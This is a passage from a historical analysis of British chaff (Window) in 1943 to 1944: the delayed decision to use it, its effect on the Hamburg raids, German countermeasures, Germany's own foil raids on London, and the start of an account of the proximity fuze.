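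That objection came from Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Home Security, who was responsible for civil defence. He still took the threat from German bombers seriously and feared the strain on civil defence if they returned in force. He suggested bombing their airfields in western Europe to reduce the danger, and said he would have to take the question of chaff to the War Cabinet.

Portal replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended" and that attacking its bases would be a waste of effort. Churchill then said the matter was too technical for the Cabinet and that he would take responsibility for the decision himself. Morrison gave way. Churchill's offer meant that Morrison would not have to answer for the consequences if German raids got worse.

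The Air Ministry signalled the decision to Bomber Command on 16 July and allowed it to use chaff from the 23rd. On the night of the 23rd, only crews in training flew, dropping leaflets over France. Bomber Command first dropped chaff the following night, on the way to Hamburg.

### What waiting cost

Two estimates of the cost were in circulation by the time of the July meeting. Both covered only the period since 1 April 1943.

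In the first estimate, Portal reckoned that chaff would have saved 230 of the 682 British long-range bombers lost (about a third), along with their crews, while German use of it would have saved 16 of the 26 German bombers shot down (about three fifths). He thus accepted that chaff would protect a German bomber over Britain much better than a British bomber over Germany, as Fighter Command feared. But by his figures, the British bombers saved would still have outnumbered the German ones by more than fourteen to one.

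The second estimate, from the Chiefs of Staff, was 286 bombers and crews, which they said was a quarter of Bomber Command's existing first-line strength. Webster and Frankland do not show how the Chiefs arrived at this number, but it is one third of 858, the number of British bombers lost since 1 April according to a report to Portal on 15 July. So both estimates seem to assume that chaff would prevent about a third of bomber losses. They differ because they start from different counts of losses, and they are not independent evidence for that assumption.

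The figure of 286 is better understood as the number of bomber losses that chaff might have prevented. The Chiefs spoke of these as bombers that might still have been flying, but that overstates how many would have survived, because a crew saved in April would have gone back to Germany in May and June. If each had flown another dozen raids at the reduced loss rate of about 3.1 per cent, nearly a third would have been lost before the meeting.

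Lancasters, Halifaxes and Stirlings carried seven men each, so the two estimates come to about 1,600 and 2,000 men killed or captured. The true totals would be somewhat lower because some of the bombers were Wellingtons, which had smaller crews. At a loss rate of 4.7 per cent per raid, a crew had about a 24 per cent chance of completing thirty operations. If chaff had cut that rate by a third, the chance would have been about 38 per cent.

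Neither estimate covers the twelve months before April 1943. Applying the same one-third saving to that period would be risky, because Bomber Command was smaller then, its streams were often thinner, and some of its chaff may have been the wrong size. Withholding chaff probably did substantial harm in that first year, but the people making the decision in July 1943 did not work out how much.

### Whether the delay was justified at the time

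Webster and Frankland describe the sixteen-month delay as the German bomber force's last achievement and a successful bluff. Churchill, defending his own decision, thought that Britain had released chaff "at about the right time". He argued that Britain could not be sure in mid-1943 how many bombers the Germans could still send, and that new raids would have hurt public morale badly if the defences had coped less well than in 1940.

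The Air Ministry's estimate of how many aircraft the Germans could send was uncertain, and the ministry roughly halved it between March and June. The lower figure strengthened the case for using chaff. The case would have held even if the March estimate had been far too low. At twice that estimate, the Germans could have sustained 60 to 80 aircraft a night, about half of what Bomber Command was averaging against Germany.

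Churchill's second reason is harder to dismiss. Portal's comparison of 230 bombers with sixteen does not address it, because Portal was counting aircraft and Morrison was worried about the people being bombed. Besides saving sixteen German bombers, foil might have led the Luftwaffe to come more often and bomb more accurately, if it had found that British night fighters could no longer stop it. Still, the number of bombers the Luftwaffe had left limited the harm it could do, and Portal had good grounds for telling Morrison that the number was small.

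A better argument for waiting through 1942 than either of Churchill's is that chaff's advantage would shrink once the Germans adapted, so it made sense to introduce it when the bombers could best exploit the initial confusion. In 1942 Bomber Command seldom had much more than 400 aircraft ready for operations, and it often failed to hit its targets. It received Oboe, a radio system that guided aircraft marking the target for others, in December 1942, and H2S, a radar that showed the ground below, in January 1943. Chaff in the summer of 1942 would therefore have protected a smaller and less accurate force than a year later. Meanwhile, Fighter Command was replacing its older radar with ten-centimetre sets that were expected to cope better with chaff.

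This argument holds only until March 1943, when the larger force went to the Ruhr with its new equipment. From then on, Bomber Command was losing aircraft at a rate that Webster and Frankland call perilously close to unbearable. The Air Staff had already documented both the losses chaff was likely to prevent and the weakness of the German bomber force, so the fear of raids on Britain no longer justified waiting.

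The remaining reason for delay was the invasion of Sicily. If losses between 1 April and 14 July were spread evenly, about 610 of the 858 bombers were lost after 1 May, the date the April conference had recommended, and cutting those losses by a third would have saved about 200. The Chiefs accepted such losses to keep German foil away from the invasion. Their choice was defensible, since a failed landing would have been far worse than losing 200 bombers, but it depended on the Germans being able to make foil, distribute it and train crews to use it within about ten weeks. The Germans took longer than that to respond with foil after Hamburg. Permission in May also might not have saved all 200 bombers, because the factories had only just begun to correct the size of the strips.

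## What chaff did at Hamburg and how German defences recovered

On the night of 24 July 1943, the crews bound for Hamburg began dropping chaff over the North Sea at 7.5° east and continued until they had crossed 7° east on the way home. The bombing began just before 1 a.m., and the plan allowed about fifty minutes for it.

The German defences fell into confusion. Webster and Frankland report that British listeners picked up radio talk between fighter controllers and pilots who plainly did not know what was going on. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly and the guns did far less damage than usual. Twelve of the 791 bombers failed to return, and fighters and guns probably each shot down about half of them. Another 31 came back damaged, including two Lancasters that collided over England and three aircraft hit by incendiaries falling from other British bombers.

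In the last six heavy raids on Hamburg before chaff, Bomber Command had lost 6.1 per cent of the aircraft it sent. At that rate it would have lost 48 on 24 July, so chaff and anything else that had changed saved about 36. An Air Ministry report written two days later claimed 78, which does not follow from the percentages it used. Three more raids on the city followed:

| Night of | Aircraft sent | Lost | Loss rate | Damaged |
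|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% | 31 |
| 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% | 49 |
| 29 July | 777 | 27 | 3.5% | 43 |
| 2 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% | 51 |
| All four | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% | 174 |

Webster and Frankland's narrative gives thirty losses for the third raid, but their total and their percentage both require 27.

By most estimates the raids killed between 34,000 and 43,000 people, nearly all of them civilians. About 1,500 died in the first raid, and most of the others died on the night of 27 July, when the fires merged into a firestorm. Bomber losses usually rose when raids on one city were repeated, because the Germans could concentrate their defences there. Chaff kept losses low enough for Bomber Command to return three times in nine nights, so it helped destroy Hamburg as well as protect the crews.

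Harris saw such deaths as part of the purpose of the bombing. According to *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, another chapter of the Canadian official history, he complained that autumn about press reports that dwelt on damage to factories. He wanted the public to know that the real goal was "the obliteration of German cities and their inhabitants".

### How the Germans adapted

The loss rate nearly tripled between the first Hamburg raid and the last. Some of that rise was probably the usual result of returning to the same target, and on 2 August the bombers also flew into violent thunderstorms. But the Germans had already begun to change their tactics.

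The Germans were already testing their quickest remedy before the British first dropped foil. In June 1943 Hajo Herrmann, a Luftwaffe major, proposed a tactic called Wild Boar, in which single-seat day fighters would fly over the target at night and find the bombers by eye in the light of fires, searchlights and flares. His pilots first used it in strength over Cologne on 3 July, three weeks before Hamburg, and claimed twelve of the thirty bombers lost that night. Anti-aircraft gunners kept their shells below an agreed height so that the fighters could attack above it. After Hamburg the Luftwaffe expanded Herrmann's unit into three wings.

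In the tactic called Wild Boar, German pilots looked for bombers by eye against the light of a burning city, so foil could not hide them. Some twin-engined crews who had worked under close radar control joined the single-seat fighters. The Government of Canada's history quotes the radar operator of one such crew, which shot down two bombers over Berlin on 23 August: "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night". The crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time. Eight nights later, German aircraft dropped white parachute flares above the bombers to light them up. Wild Boar was dangerous for the single-seat fighters because they had few instruments for flying at night. Accidents multiplied in the bad autumn weather, and the Luftwaffe gave up the tactic in the spring of 1944.

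A second change lasted longer. The Germans recognised what the foil was during a raid on Essen on 25 July, one night after its first use. By the 27th their controllers had largely stopped trying to guide one fighter to one bomber. Instead they broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream and left the pilots to find targets within it. This worked because the belt of false echoes still showed roughly where the bombers were. The strips also returned little echo to the Freya early-warning radars, whose wavelengths were about ten times the strips' length. On 29 July the night fighters probably made nearly a hundred interceptions.

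Viktor von Lossberg, a Luftwaffe staff officer, put a fuller version of this method to his superiors on the same day. It became known as Tame Boar. Twin-engined fighters gathered at beacons, waited for the controller to work out where the bombers were going, and then joined the stream and flew along with it. Its development shows in how early the fighters arrived:

- On 23 August the controller named Berlin as the probable target 67 minutes before the attack was due to start, and ordered all night fighters there 26 minutes later. Most of the fighting took place near the city.
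- In October a single controller could direct almost the entire night-fighter force.
- In December the fighters reached the stream before the target on most of the big raids.
- In January 1944 they twice met it over the North Sea.

The Germans also modified their radar to resist chaff. The Würzlaus attachment used the Doppler effect to help Würzburg operators pick out aircraft, and the Nürnberg attachment let them listen for the flutter that a turning propeller puts on an echo. Controllers were using modified Würzburgs by 22 October, when Bomber Command raided Kassel, though the Government of Canada's account does not name the modification. That night the Germans also used a receiver called Naxos to track the bombers by their H2S radar transmissions. They directed 193 fighters to Kassel, and 43 of the 569 bombers (7.6 per cent) were lost.

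The fighters' radar took longest to replace. Lichtenstein was close enough to Würzburg in frequency for the same foil to disrupt both. Its successor, Lichtenstein SN-2, worked at about 90 megahertz:

λ = 300,000,000 / 90,000,000 ≈ 3.3 metres

L = λ / 2 ≈ 1.7 metres

A 27-centimetre strip was about a sixth of the length needed to resonate at SN-2's frequency, so a fighter with this radar could search a cloud of British foil for bombers. The first sets reached squadrons in the autumn of 1943 and became common early in 1944. The British captured one only in July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake, and then began dropping much longer strips to jam the radar.

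### Loss rates up to Nuremberg

The rates below come from Webster and Frankland, except the one for the second Berlin raid, which comes from the Government of Canada. They cover major raids on Germany unless the table names a single target.

| Date | Raids | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| March–July 1943 | Battle of the Ruhr, before chaff | 4.7% |
| 24 July–2 August | Hamburg, four raids | 2.8% |
| 17 August | Peenemünde | 6.7% |
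| 23 August | Berlin | 7.7% |
| 31 August | Berlin | 7.6% |
| 3 September | Berlin, Lancasters only | 6.3% |
| October | All major raids | 3.9% |
| November | All major raids | 3.6% |
| December | Berlin, four raids | 4.8% |
| January 1944 | Berlin, six raids | 6.1% |
| January | Stettin, Brunswick and Magdeburg | 7.2% |
| February | Berlin and Leipzig | 7.1% |
| 24 March | Berlin | 9.1% |
| 26 March | Essen | 1.3% |
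| 30 March | Nuremberg | 11.8% |

Bomber losses on major raids on Germany eventually rose above their level before chaff, although Churchill later claimed that they never returned to it. Between 18 November 1943 and the end of March 1944, Bomber Command lost 1,047 aircraft from 20,224 sorties, or 5.2 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in the Ruhr before chaff. Monthly losses also rose, from about 200 aircraft to about 240. In April 1944 Harris told the Air Ministry that his tactical innovations were "practically exhausted" and asked for fighters to protect his bombers.

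One way to defend part of the claim is to count every kind of operation. Bomber Command had begun to attack French railways by March 1944, and it lost only eight heavy bombers in 1,947 sorties to France that month. Including those sorties lowers the overall loss rate, but it is little evidence of how well chaff was working over Germany. A better defence is to compare raids on the same city. Webster and Frankland say that the winter's loss rate over Berlin, 5.4 per cent, was about half the usual rate in earlier years, though those earlier raids were far fewer and many of the aircraft were worse.

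### How much of the change was due to chaff

Distance explains much of the jump in the loss rate in August. Hamburg lies near the coast, so the bombers spent little time over Germany, whereas a raid on Berlin gave the fighters much longer to find them. Without the six raids of chaff's first ten days (four on Hamburg, one each on Essen and Remscheid), the total for 24 July to 18 November is 571 losses in about 13,000 sorties, or 4.4 per cent. Leaving out the three Berlin raids as well lowers the rate to about 4.0 per cent, which is still below the Ruhr figure even though many of the flights were longer.

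Moonlight and weather could matter as much. The bombers attacked Peenemünde, the research station on the Baltic coast where Germany was developing its V-weapons, in bright moonlight because they needed to see particular buildings. Losses in November were low largely because the weather kept fighters from finding the bombers. On 24 March unexpected winds scattered the bombers across heavily defended areas, and guns seem to have shot down more than fifty of the 72 aircraft lost.

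Bad planning and bad luck both added to the losses on the Nuremberg raid. The bombers flew nearly 250 miles in a straight line, close to two beacons where night fighters gathered, without extensive diversions to draw the fighters away. There was a half moon, the expected cloud did not appear, and the bombers left condensation trails. The raid's loss rate of 11.8 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how much less effective chaff had become, although the rates in January and February show that its effectiveness had declined.

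The type of aircraft also made a large difference. On 23 August Bomber Command lost 5.4 per cent of its Lancasters, 8.8 per cent of its Halifaxes and 12.9 per cent of its Stirlings. Lancasters made up 44 per cent of the force on the first Hamburg raid, but flew 72 per cent of the sorties in the winter campaign. Over that winter they had a loss rate of 4.6 per cent, against 6.6 per cent for all the other aircraft. With the Hamburg mix of aircraft the winter rate would have been roughly:

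0.44 × 4.6 + 0.56 × 6.6 ≈ 5.7 per cent

So the better aircraft concealed about half a percentage point of the German recovery.

Crew experience also affected losses. In June 1943, before chaff, the bomber group with the lowest loss rate lost 3.8 per cent of its sorties and the new Canadian group lost 7.1 per cent, according to the Government of Canada, whose researchers eventually traced much of the Canadians' trouble to inexperienced crews. The gap between the two groups was several times the fall in Bomber Command's overall loss rate, which went from 4.7 per cent during the Ruhr campaign to 4.1 per cent in the four months after chaff appeared. A modest change in the mix of experienced and inexperienced crews could therefore have hidden or exaggerated the effect of chaff.

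Mosquito bombers offer a rough control group, because they usually operated alone or in small groups and so were not hidden by other aircraft's chaff. Webster and Frankland note that Mosquito casualties rose after July 1943, while those of the heavy bombers fell. This suggests that the defences had not simply weakened against all aircraft. The evidence is thin, because only thirteen Mosquitoes were lost in 819 independent sorties, and their loss rate dropped to about half a per cent that winter while the heavy bombers suffered more.

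The Remscheid raid of 30 July allows a similar comparison within one night. Bomber Command lost fifteen of 273 aircraft, and eight of those lost were from a group of 87 Stirlings that had fallen behind schedule. The foil dropped by the bomber stream probably no longer protected them. But Stirlings also flew lower and slower than Lancasters, so foil may not explain the whole difference.

From late September Bomber Command added other forms of deception, so the loss rate after that no longer measures the effect of chaff alone. Small forces dropped foil and flares over one city while the main force bombed another. Transmitters drowned out the German controllers' commentary, and from 22 October a system called Corona broadcast false instructions in German. During a raid on Ludwigshafen on 17 November, its false orders led most of the night fighters to land, and the British lost only one of 83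 bombers. In early January a few Mosquitoes over Berlin drew most of the fighters away from Stettin, where the main force lost fifteen of 358 aircraft. Fighter support helped less. British intruder squadrons, which hunted German fighters around their bases, claimed twenty aircraft in September and only six over the next three months.

R. V. Jones drew a different lesson from the low losses at Bochum on 29 September. The German controllers had sent their fighters to Bremen, and by the time they realised their mistake the bombers had nearly finished. Jones advised Portal to use smaller forces that could finish quickly. Results in early October seemed to support him. Small Lancaster raids on Hagen, Munich and Stuttgart lost between 0.8 and 2.7 per cent of their aircraft, while raids by 500 or more aircraft lost about 5 per cent on average. Harris preferred to keep sending large forces because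 he wanted to destroy each target in as few raids as possible.

Chaff's clearest lasting benefit was against anti-aircraft guns. Anti-aircraft fire caused most of the damage to bombers that got home, and the share of sorties ending in damage fell from 11.5 per cent in the Ruhr to 6.6 per cent between late July and mid-November. In the winter campaign it was 8.3 per cent, more than a quarter below the Ruhr figure. Part of the difference reflects the Ruhr's unusually strong defences, but Berlin also had formidable guns. Gunners firing through cloud had to rely on radar, while fighter pilots could search by eye once they were near the bomber stream.

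The large advantage over fighters therefore lasted for about ten days. A smaller one probably continued until late November, though it became harder to separate from the effects of jamming, decoys and fog. By January it had disappeared on long flights across northern Germany, where Webster and Frankland judge that the Germans had more than recovered what they lost in July. Some advantage survived on short flights. At Essen on 26 March 1944 Bomber Command lost nine of 705 aircraft (1.3 per cent), compared with 4.5 per cent in its five raids there during the Battle of the Ruhr. One night is weak evidence, but the low loss rate fits what is known of Tame Boar, which needed time to get fighters into the bomber stream.

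### Whether earlier use would have saved more aircraft

The wartime estimates of 230 and 286 bombers saved assumed that chaff would keep preventing about a third of losses. It did better over Hamburg and much worse afterwards. Bomber Command's overall loss rate in the four months after chaff appeared was 13 per cent below the Ruhr rate. The same reduction would have saved about 110 of the 858 bombers lost between 1 April and 14 July. The true number could have been higher, because the Ruhr was close to England and short raids suited chaff.

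Against that gain has to be set an earlier German recovery. Suppose, pessimistically, that using chaff in April had brought the whole of it forward by sixteen weeks, so that the bombers met the winter's loss rate from July onwards. Over the 17,021 sorties flown between 24 July and 18 November, the extra losses would have been:

17,021 × (0.052 − 0.041) ≈ 190 aircraft

On this assumption, earlier use would have cost more bombers than it saved.

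The assumption is too harsh, because much of the recovery did not begin with chaff. Wild Boar was already in action on 3 July. Engineers were developing SN-2 before the Hamburg raids, and the slow introduction of the original Lichtenstein had shown that using chaff earlier could not have produced finished sets quickly. The winter's high losses also came partly from raids on Berlin and Leipzig, which Bomber Command would not have flown any sooner just because it had chaff. Earlier use would most clearly have brought forward the running commentary, since the Germans improvised it in three days. Using chaff from April 1943 would therefore probably have saved aircraft overall, though closer to a hundred than to the numbers given to Churchill in July.

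The surprise would have been worth less in 1942, because raids were smaller and the Germans would probably have understood what was happening at least as quickly as they did in 1943. At the 1942 loss rate of 4.1 per cent, four raids by 400 aircraft each would have lost about 66 bombers. If chaff had cut losses as sharply as it did over Hamburg, it would have saved about 26 of them. It saved about 60 in the four Hamburg raids, assuming they would otherwise have suffered the Ruhr loss rate. The thousand-bomber raids of summer 1942 were the exception, and would have been the best occasion to use chaff that year.

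After the surprise wore off, Bomber Command would have faced a looser German system without the means it later used to mislead the defenders. Corona did not yet exist, and there were few Mosquitoes to send on diversions. But the Germans had fewer night fighters in 1942, and most of their crews depended on the close control that foil disrupted.

The best argument for using chaff from 1942 is its effect on anti-aircraft guns, because the Germans never fully restored their guns' accuracy. The Air Staff attributed about 30 per cent of bomber losses to the guns. If chaff had cut those losses by a third, roughly in line with the fall in damage after July 1943, it would have saved one in ten of the bombers the Germans shot down for as long as it stayed in use, even if the night fighters had recovered completely.

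## What Germany and Japan knew about chaff, and their own use of it

Using chaff earlier would probably have saved British bombers, but it might also have led Germany to use it over England sooner. By the time of the Hamburg raids, German engineers had already been discussing chaff as a threat for at least nine months, and probably for eighteen.

### German warnings and tests

The best evidence is a German timetable of work on foil, which the radar historian Fritz Trenkle dated to about December 1943. *Düppel considerations*, a web page on wartime German radar, summarises it. The entries before Hamburg are:

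- 19 January 1942: a conference of professors discussed how to counter foil.
- 22 August 1941 (as printed): A. E. Hoffmann-Heyden pointed out that foil could jam radar.
- 29 October 1942: a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action against it.
- 18 November 1942: a Dr Stützer gave a talk on possible countermeasures.
- 10 December 1942: Hans Plendl, a senior figure in German radio research, received orders to start work on them.
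- 6 January 1943: the test establishment at Werneuchen reported on jamming by foil and suggested trying a remedy based on the Doppler effect.

The entry dated August 1941 comes between January and October 1942 in a list that is otherwise in date order, so "1941" is probably a slip for 1942. *Düppel considerations* still claims that the Germans were testing foil in 1941. The first test report in the timetable is from Werneuchen, which fits better with other accounts that put the first German trials around 1942. Those accounts say the German code name, Düppel, came from the estate where the trials took place, but Trenkle thought it came from a battle in Schleswig-Holstein.

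The air ministry called for action five days after British intelligence reported it as "certain" that the Germans understood chaff. The report was right, and the Germans were worried about chaff for the same reason Fighter Command was.

The evidence for Göring's ban is weaker. Churchill writes that a German technician proposed using foil, and that Göring saw the danger to Germany's own defences, impounded the papers and ordered that nobody ever mention the idea. Churchill learned this after the war and gives neither the technician's name nor a date. The RAF Museum gives the same reason for German restraint but cites no evidence. The wartime timetable shows that the Germans knew about foil, but not why they left it unused.

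A complete ban is also hard to believe, at least in 1942, when officials were giving talks and issuing orders about foil. Göring may have imposed one later, or exempted a small group working on countermeasures.

The Germans got little protection from what they knew about chaff. Werneuchen had suggested the Doppler method in January 1943, but the first demonstration of the Würzlaus attachment listed in the timetable was on 10 August, seventeen days after the first Hamburg raid. A later version was demonstrated on 11 September, along with the Nürnberg attachment. If Göring did restrict discussion of chaff, he may have slowed work on countermeasures.

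According to Weapons and Warfare, General Kammhuber, who had built the German night defences, said after the war that the British had chosen exactly the right moment to introduce chaff. If they had used it earlier, he thought, German industry could probably have produced large numbers of radar sets immune to it, but by July 1943 the V-2 rocket and other programmes were taking up almost all of industry's capacity. A real attack would certainly have given the work more urgency than a memorandum did. But in 1942 Germany had only about a tenth of Britain's radar research capacity, spread over more than a hundred small institutes, and that November the electronics firm Telefunken closed its centimetre-wave laboratory. German industry probably could not have re-equipped the defences quickly in either year.

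### Japan's "deceiving paper"

Japan developed chaff independently. Lieutenant Commander Sudo Hajime of the Japanese navy devised a version called giman-shi, or "deceiving paper", and Japanese aircraft used it with some success in night fighting over the Solomon Islands in mid-1943. A shortage of aluminium limited how much they could drop. They were still using it in February 1945, before a kamikaze attack on the carrier USS Saratoga off Iwo Jima.

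"Mid-1943" is too vague to show whether giman-shi came before the first Hamburg raid on 24 July, though it may well have. Neither Churchill's account of the British decision nor the summary of the German timetable mentions it, so there is no sign that London or Berlin knew. The news would have mattered to both. The British would have learned that chaff was already in use against their American allies, leaving even less of a secret to protect.

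### Why both air forces held back

Each air force could drop chaff or abstain, which gives four possible outcomes. The table fills them in with Portal's estimates of July 1943 for the bombers that chaff would have saved since 1 April:

| | Germany abstains | Germany drops chaff |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain abstains** | Nobody saves any bombers | Germany saves 16 |
| **Britain drops chaff** | Britain saves 230 | Britain saves 230, Germany saves 16 |

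If the other side's behaviour were fixed, each air force would do better by dropping chaff. It would save Britain 230 bombers whether or not Germany used it, and Germany sixteen whether or not Britain did. Each held back because it expected the other to follow. One side could have chaff to itself only until the other replied, so in the long run the choice was between both using it and neither using it.

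Both sides can prefer that nobody uses it, but only if each fears the enemy's bombers more than it values its own. That was a natural attitude, since a German bomber that got home could return and kill more people in London. Suppose a commander considers one enemy bomber saved to be as bad as losing w of his own. He gains from both sides using chaff only if:

own bombers saved > w × enemy bombers saved

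If w is 3 and each side would save about the same number, neither wants to start. If one side would save more than three times as many as the other, it should start, and the weaker side has even more reason to hope it won't.

When the Chiefs of Staff first approved chaff in April 1942, British and German bombing raids were closer in size than they would ever be again. Bomber Command had sent 234 aircraft to Lübeck on 28 March. Until then, Hitler had avoided large raids on Britain for fear of reprisals, according to ibiblio's *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence. After Lübeck he ordered the Baedeker raids on historic English towns with weak defences. German bombers flew about 250 sorties against Bath on two nights in late April, or about 125 a night.

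Portal later assumed that chaff would prevent about a third of British losses and three fifths of German ones. If the two forces had similar loss rates, those fractions give:

British bombers saved / German bombers saved ≈ (234 × 0.34) / (125 × 0.62) ≈ 1.0

Single nights are a crude measure of bomber strength, and the Luftwaffe reached its totals that spring only by calling in training units and flying some aircraft twice. Still, holding back chaff could reasonably have suited both sides that April. But five weeks after the Bath raids, more than a thousand British aircraft bombed Cologne, and the Germans replied the next night with eighty or ninety crews sent to Canterbury.

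The Cologne raid was exceptional, but the gap kept widening. By July 1943 Portal's estimates implied that Britain should hold back chaff only if its leaders thought one German bomber saved by it was worse than fourteen British bombers lost without it. Germany had strong reasons not to reveal chaff, and it did not give any to its bombers even after they resumed raids on English towns in 1942.

### The first German foil raids

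German aircraft dropped chaff during a raid on the night of 7 October 1943. The strips were 80 centimetres long and about two wide, a size that suited Fighter Command's older 1.5-metre radar. The raid came 75 days, or nearly eleven weeks, after the first raid on Hamburg, though some accounts put the gap at six weeks.

The Germans first used foil eleven weeks after the British did. They had little to learn from the British strips, so they probably spent most of that time deciding to use foil, cutting it to suit British radar and supplying it to their squadrons. Large-scale use took about seven months, with German bombers dropping large quantities over London by February 1944.

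The shorter interval makes the Chiefs' worry about Sicily look more reasonable. If Bomber Command had begun using chaff on 1 May 1943, as the April conference recommended, and the Germans had taken the same 75 days, German foil would have first appeared on 15 July, five days after the Allied landings. A small first drop might have done little harm, and the Germans might have reacted more slowly in May than they did after the shock of Hamburg. But the Chiefs could not have known that, and the fighting in Sicily lasted until mid-August.

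On 2 December, German bombers attacked Bari, a port in southern Italy that the Allies were using to supply a campaign, and deceived Allied radar with foil. This was a more successful use of chaff than any the Germans managed over England. The raid gives some idea of what the Allies had feared, though it came long after the invasion of Sicily was over.

### The raids on London in early 1944

The retaliation Fighter Command had feared since 1942 came in January 1944. Major-General Dietrich Peltz assembled 524 bombers and fighter-bombers, 462 of them fit to fly, for a campaign the Germans called Steinbock and Londoners called the Baby Blitz. According to ibiblio's *The Watch on the Base*, a later chapter of the official history, the bombers carried about 500 tons of bombs in the first raid, on 21 January. About half fell on land, and little more than thirty tons hit London.

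Most of the crews had little training and relied on a few pathfinders to mark the target. Bombing became more accurate in February, when the pathfinders placed their flares better. On 18 February, about three quarters of the bombers that got through the defences hit Greater London, despite thick cloud. But the force was shrinking, and the last four major raids in March averaged less than a third of the effort of the first night.

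| Month, 1944 | Major raids | German loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | London, two | Nearly 8% |
| February | London, seven | About 5% |
| March | London, four; Hull and Bristol, one each | Over 8% |

Memorial Flight Club's *Operation Steinbock* puts German losses by the end of May at 329 aircraft, or 63 per cent of those committed, and attributes most of them to night fighters. The percentage matches Peltz's starting strength of 524. Osprey Publishing's *Operation Steinbock 1944* quotes Peltz as later comparing the raids to "a few drops of water on a hot stone".

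The bombers used plenty of foil. Ghost Bombers, a website that draws on German and British archives, describes a crewman in each larger aircraft throwing out 1,000 strips every thirty seconds, starting 50 kilometres off the English coast, and 1,000 every five seconds over the target. On the older British radars, 1,000 well-separated strips would have produced about as much echo as four British bundles did on a Würzburg. People in south-east England soon found the strips, and TIME speculated that foil had helped the raiders get through.

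The German bomber command in the west was pleased with the results. At the end of February, its radio listeners reported that British controllers were confused, searchlight crews had lowered their beams, and night fighters had chased one another several times. These claims come from the side that dropped the foil, and Ghost Bombers doubts the same staff's claim that their bombers flew in a tight stream and attacked within fifteen minutes. But the staff also admitted that British anti-aircraft fire remained well aimed, so they were not simply reporting what their superiors wanted to hear.

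Foil therefore seems to have caused real trouble for some British radar operators and fighter crews without disabling the defences. Strips 80 centimetres long were a poor match for ten-centimetre radar. That may explain why anti-aircraft fire stayed accurate, though the German reports do not show which radar sets were aiming the guns.

### Why the retaliation did so little

The Luftwaffe was too small to do to London what Bomber Command had done to Hamburg, however well its foil worked. The British dropped more than 8,500 tons of bombs on Hamburg in four nights, according to NZETC, a New Zealand digital library. Peltz's force set out with about 500 tons on its strongest night, and most of that missed. Foil could not have helped the crews find London, even if it had saved every German bomber.

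What foil might have done is keep the campaign going. At 5 to 8 per cent a raid, the Germans were losing aircraft at least as fast as Bomber Command did over Germany that winter, and they had far fewer to lose. If foil prevented three fifths of German losses, as Portal had expected, the loss rates without it would have been:

February: 5 / 0.4 ≈ 12 per cent

January and March: 8 / 0.4 = 20 per cent

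Rates like that, month after month, are hard to believe, when Bomber Command's losses even in the Nuremberg disaster were 11.8 per cent. Foil probably protected the Germans much less than Portal had feared. Better radar is one explanation. The official history also credits the fast Mosquito night fighter, better guns and more experienced controllers, while poor German training must have made the bombers easier to catch. Nobody can tell from the loss rates alone how much each cause contributed.

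The improvement in British radar is still the best defence of the delay, at least for 1942. If Bomber Command had begun dropping chaff in late April 1942 and the Germans had responded in kind after eleven weeks, German chaff would have arrived in early July, when many British night fighters still had 1.5-metre radar. At the end of July the Luftwaffe made three raids on Birmingham and one on Hull, and lost 27 aircraft. On Portal's assumption, chaff would have saved sixteen of them. The raids would probably still have been inaccurate, since only 34 tons of bombs fell on Birmingham and three on Hull, but the Germans could have continued them for longer.

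By 1943 this argument was much weaker, because the newer sets were arriving and Britain could count on some time to prepare even after it used chaff. Churchill's June conference ordered urgent work on countermeasures. German foil first appeared fifteen weeks after the conference, and the main raids on London began seven months after it. If the Chiefs had decided at the start of 1943 when to use chaff, Fighter Command could have received the same order sooner and gone on fitting new radar while the Germans were getting their foil ready.

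## How the proximity fuze worked and how hard it was to copy

Germany answered British foil with its own in eleven weeks, because anyone who knew a radar's wavelength could cut strips to match it. The principle of the proximity fuze was not much harder to understand. Merle Tuve, the American physicist whose team first made it work in shells, said it needed no new technical idea, since "all of the ideas are simple and well known everywhere". But it was hard to build a radio that still worked after being fired from a gun, and to make millions of them.

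### How a shell sensed an aircraft

The fuze was a small radio station in the nose of the shell, and it worked in four steps:

1. A transmitter sent out a continuous radio wave, with the metal body of the shell serving as its aerial.
2. Any aircraft close to the shell's path reflected part of the wave.
3. The shell and the aircraft were approaching each other, so the reflected wave came back at a slightly higher frequency. When it mixed with the outgoing wave, the combined signal grew stronger and weaker in a regular rhythm called a beat, at a rate equal to the difference between the two frequencies.
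4. An amplifier strengthened the beat. Once the beat was strong enough, it switched on a gas-filled tube, which sent a current through the detonator.

The change in frequency is the same Doppler shift that the Germans used to pick out bombers among foil. Hinman and Brunetti (1946), in *Radio Proximity Fuze Design*, calculate it in the same way, as twice the closing speed divided by the wavelength. A transmitter working at 200 megahertz has a wavelength of 1.5 metres. If the shell and its target are closing at 300 metres per second:

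Δf = 2 × 300 / 1.5 = 400 hertz

That is a change of only two parts in a million, but mixing the two waves turned it into a 400-hertz signal, low enough for a simple amplifier to handle.

The beat grew stronger as the shell neared its target. The power of an echo from a small object rises about sixteenfold when the distance halves, so the designers could set roughly how close the shell had to come before the tube switched on. They also built the amplifier to respond only to beats in the expected frequency range, which kept most other electrical noise from setting off the shell. As a shell draws level with an aircraft, its closing speed falls and the beat slows. The designers used this to time the burst for when the fragments, which fly mostly sideways, were most likely to hit.

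### Surviving the shot

People in several countries had suggested proximity fuzes long before 1940, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, which reprints official American reports. Inventors had patented some, but the patents did not explain how to manufacture one. In Britain, the radar designer W. A. S. Butement proposed a radio fuze in October 1939. He and his colleagues tested prototypes in rockets the following summer. The British gave their circuits to the United States in September 1940, but they doubted that anyone could make a fuze rugged enough for a gun before the war ended. Tuve later said the British design was "not the one we made to work".

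A rocket accelerates at about 100 g, or 100 times the acceleration of gravity, while a shell leaving a gun can reach 20,000 g. The fuze depended on vacuum tubes, glass bulbs with fine wires inside that amplified signals before transistors existed. At 20,000 g, a tube weighing one gram presses on its mounting as hard as a 20-kilogram weight. The shell also spins at up to 30,000 revolutions per minute, which adds an outward force of about 10,000 g on a part one centimetre from the axis.

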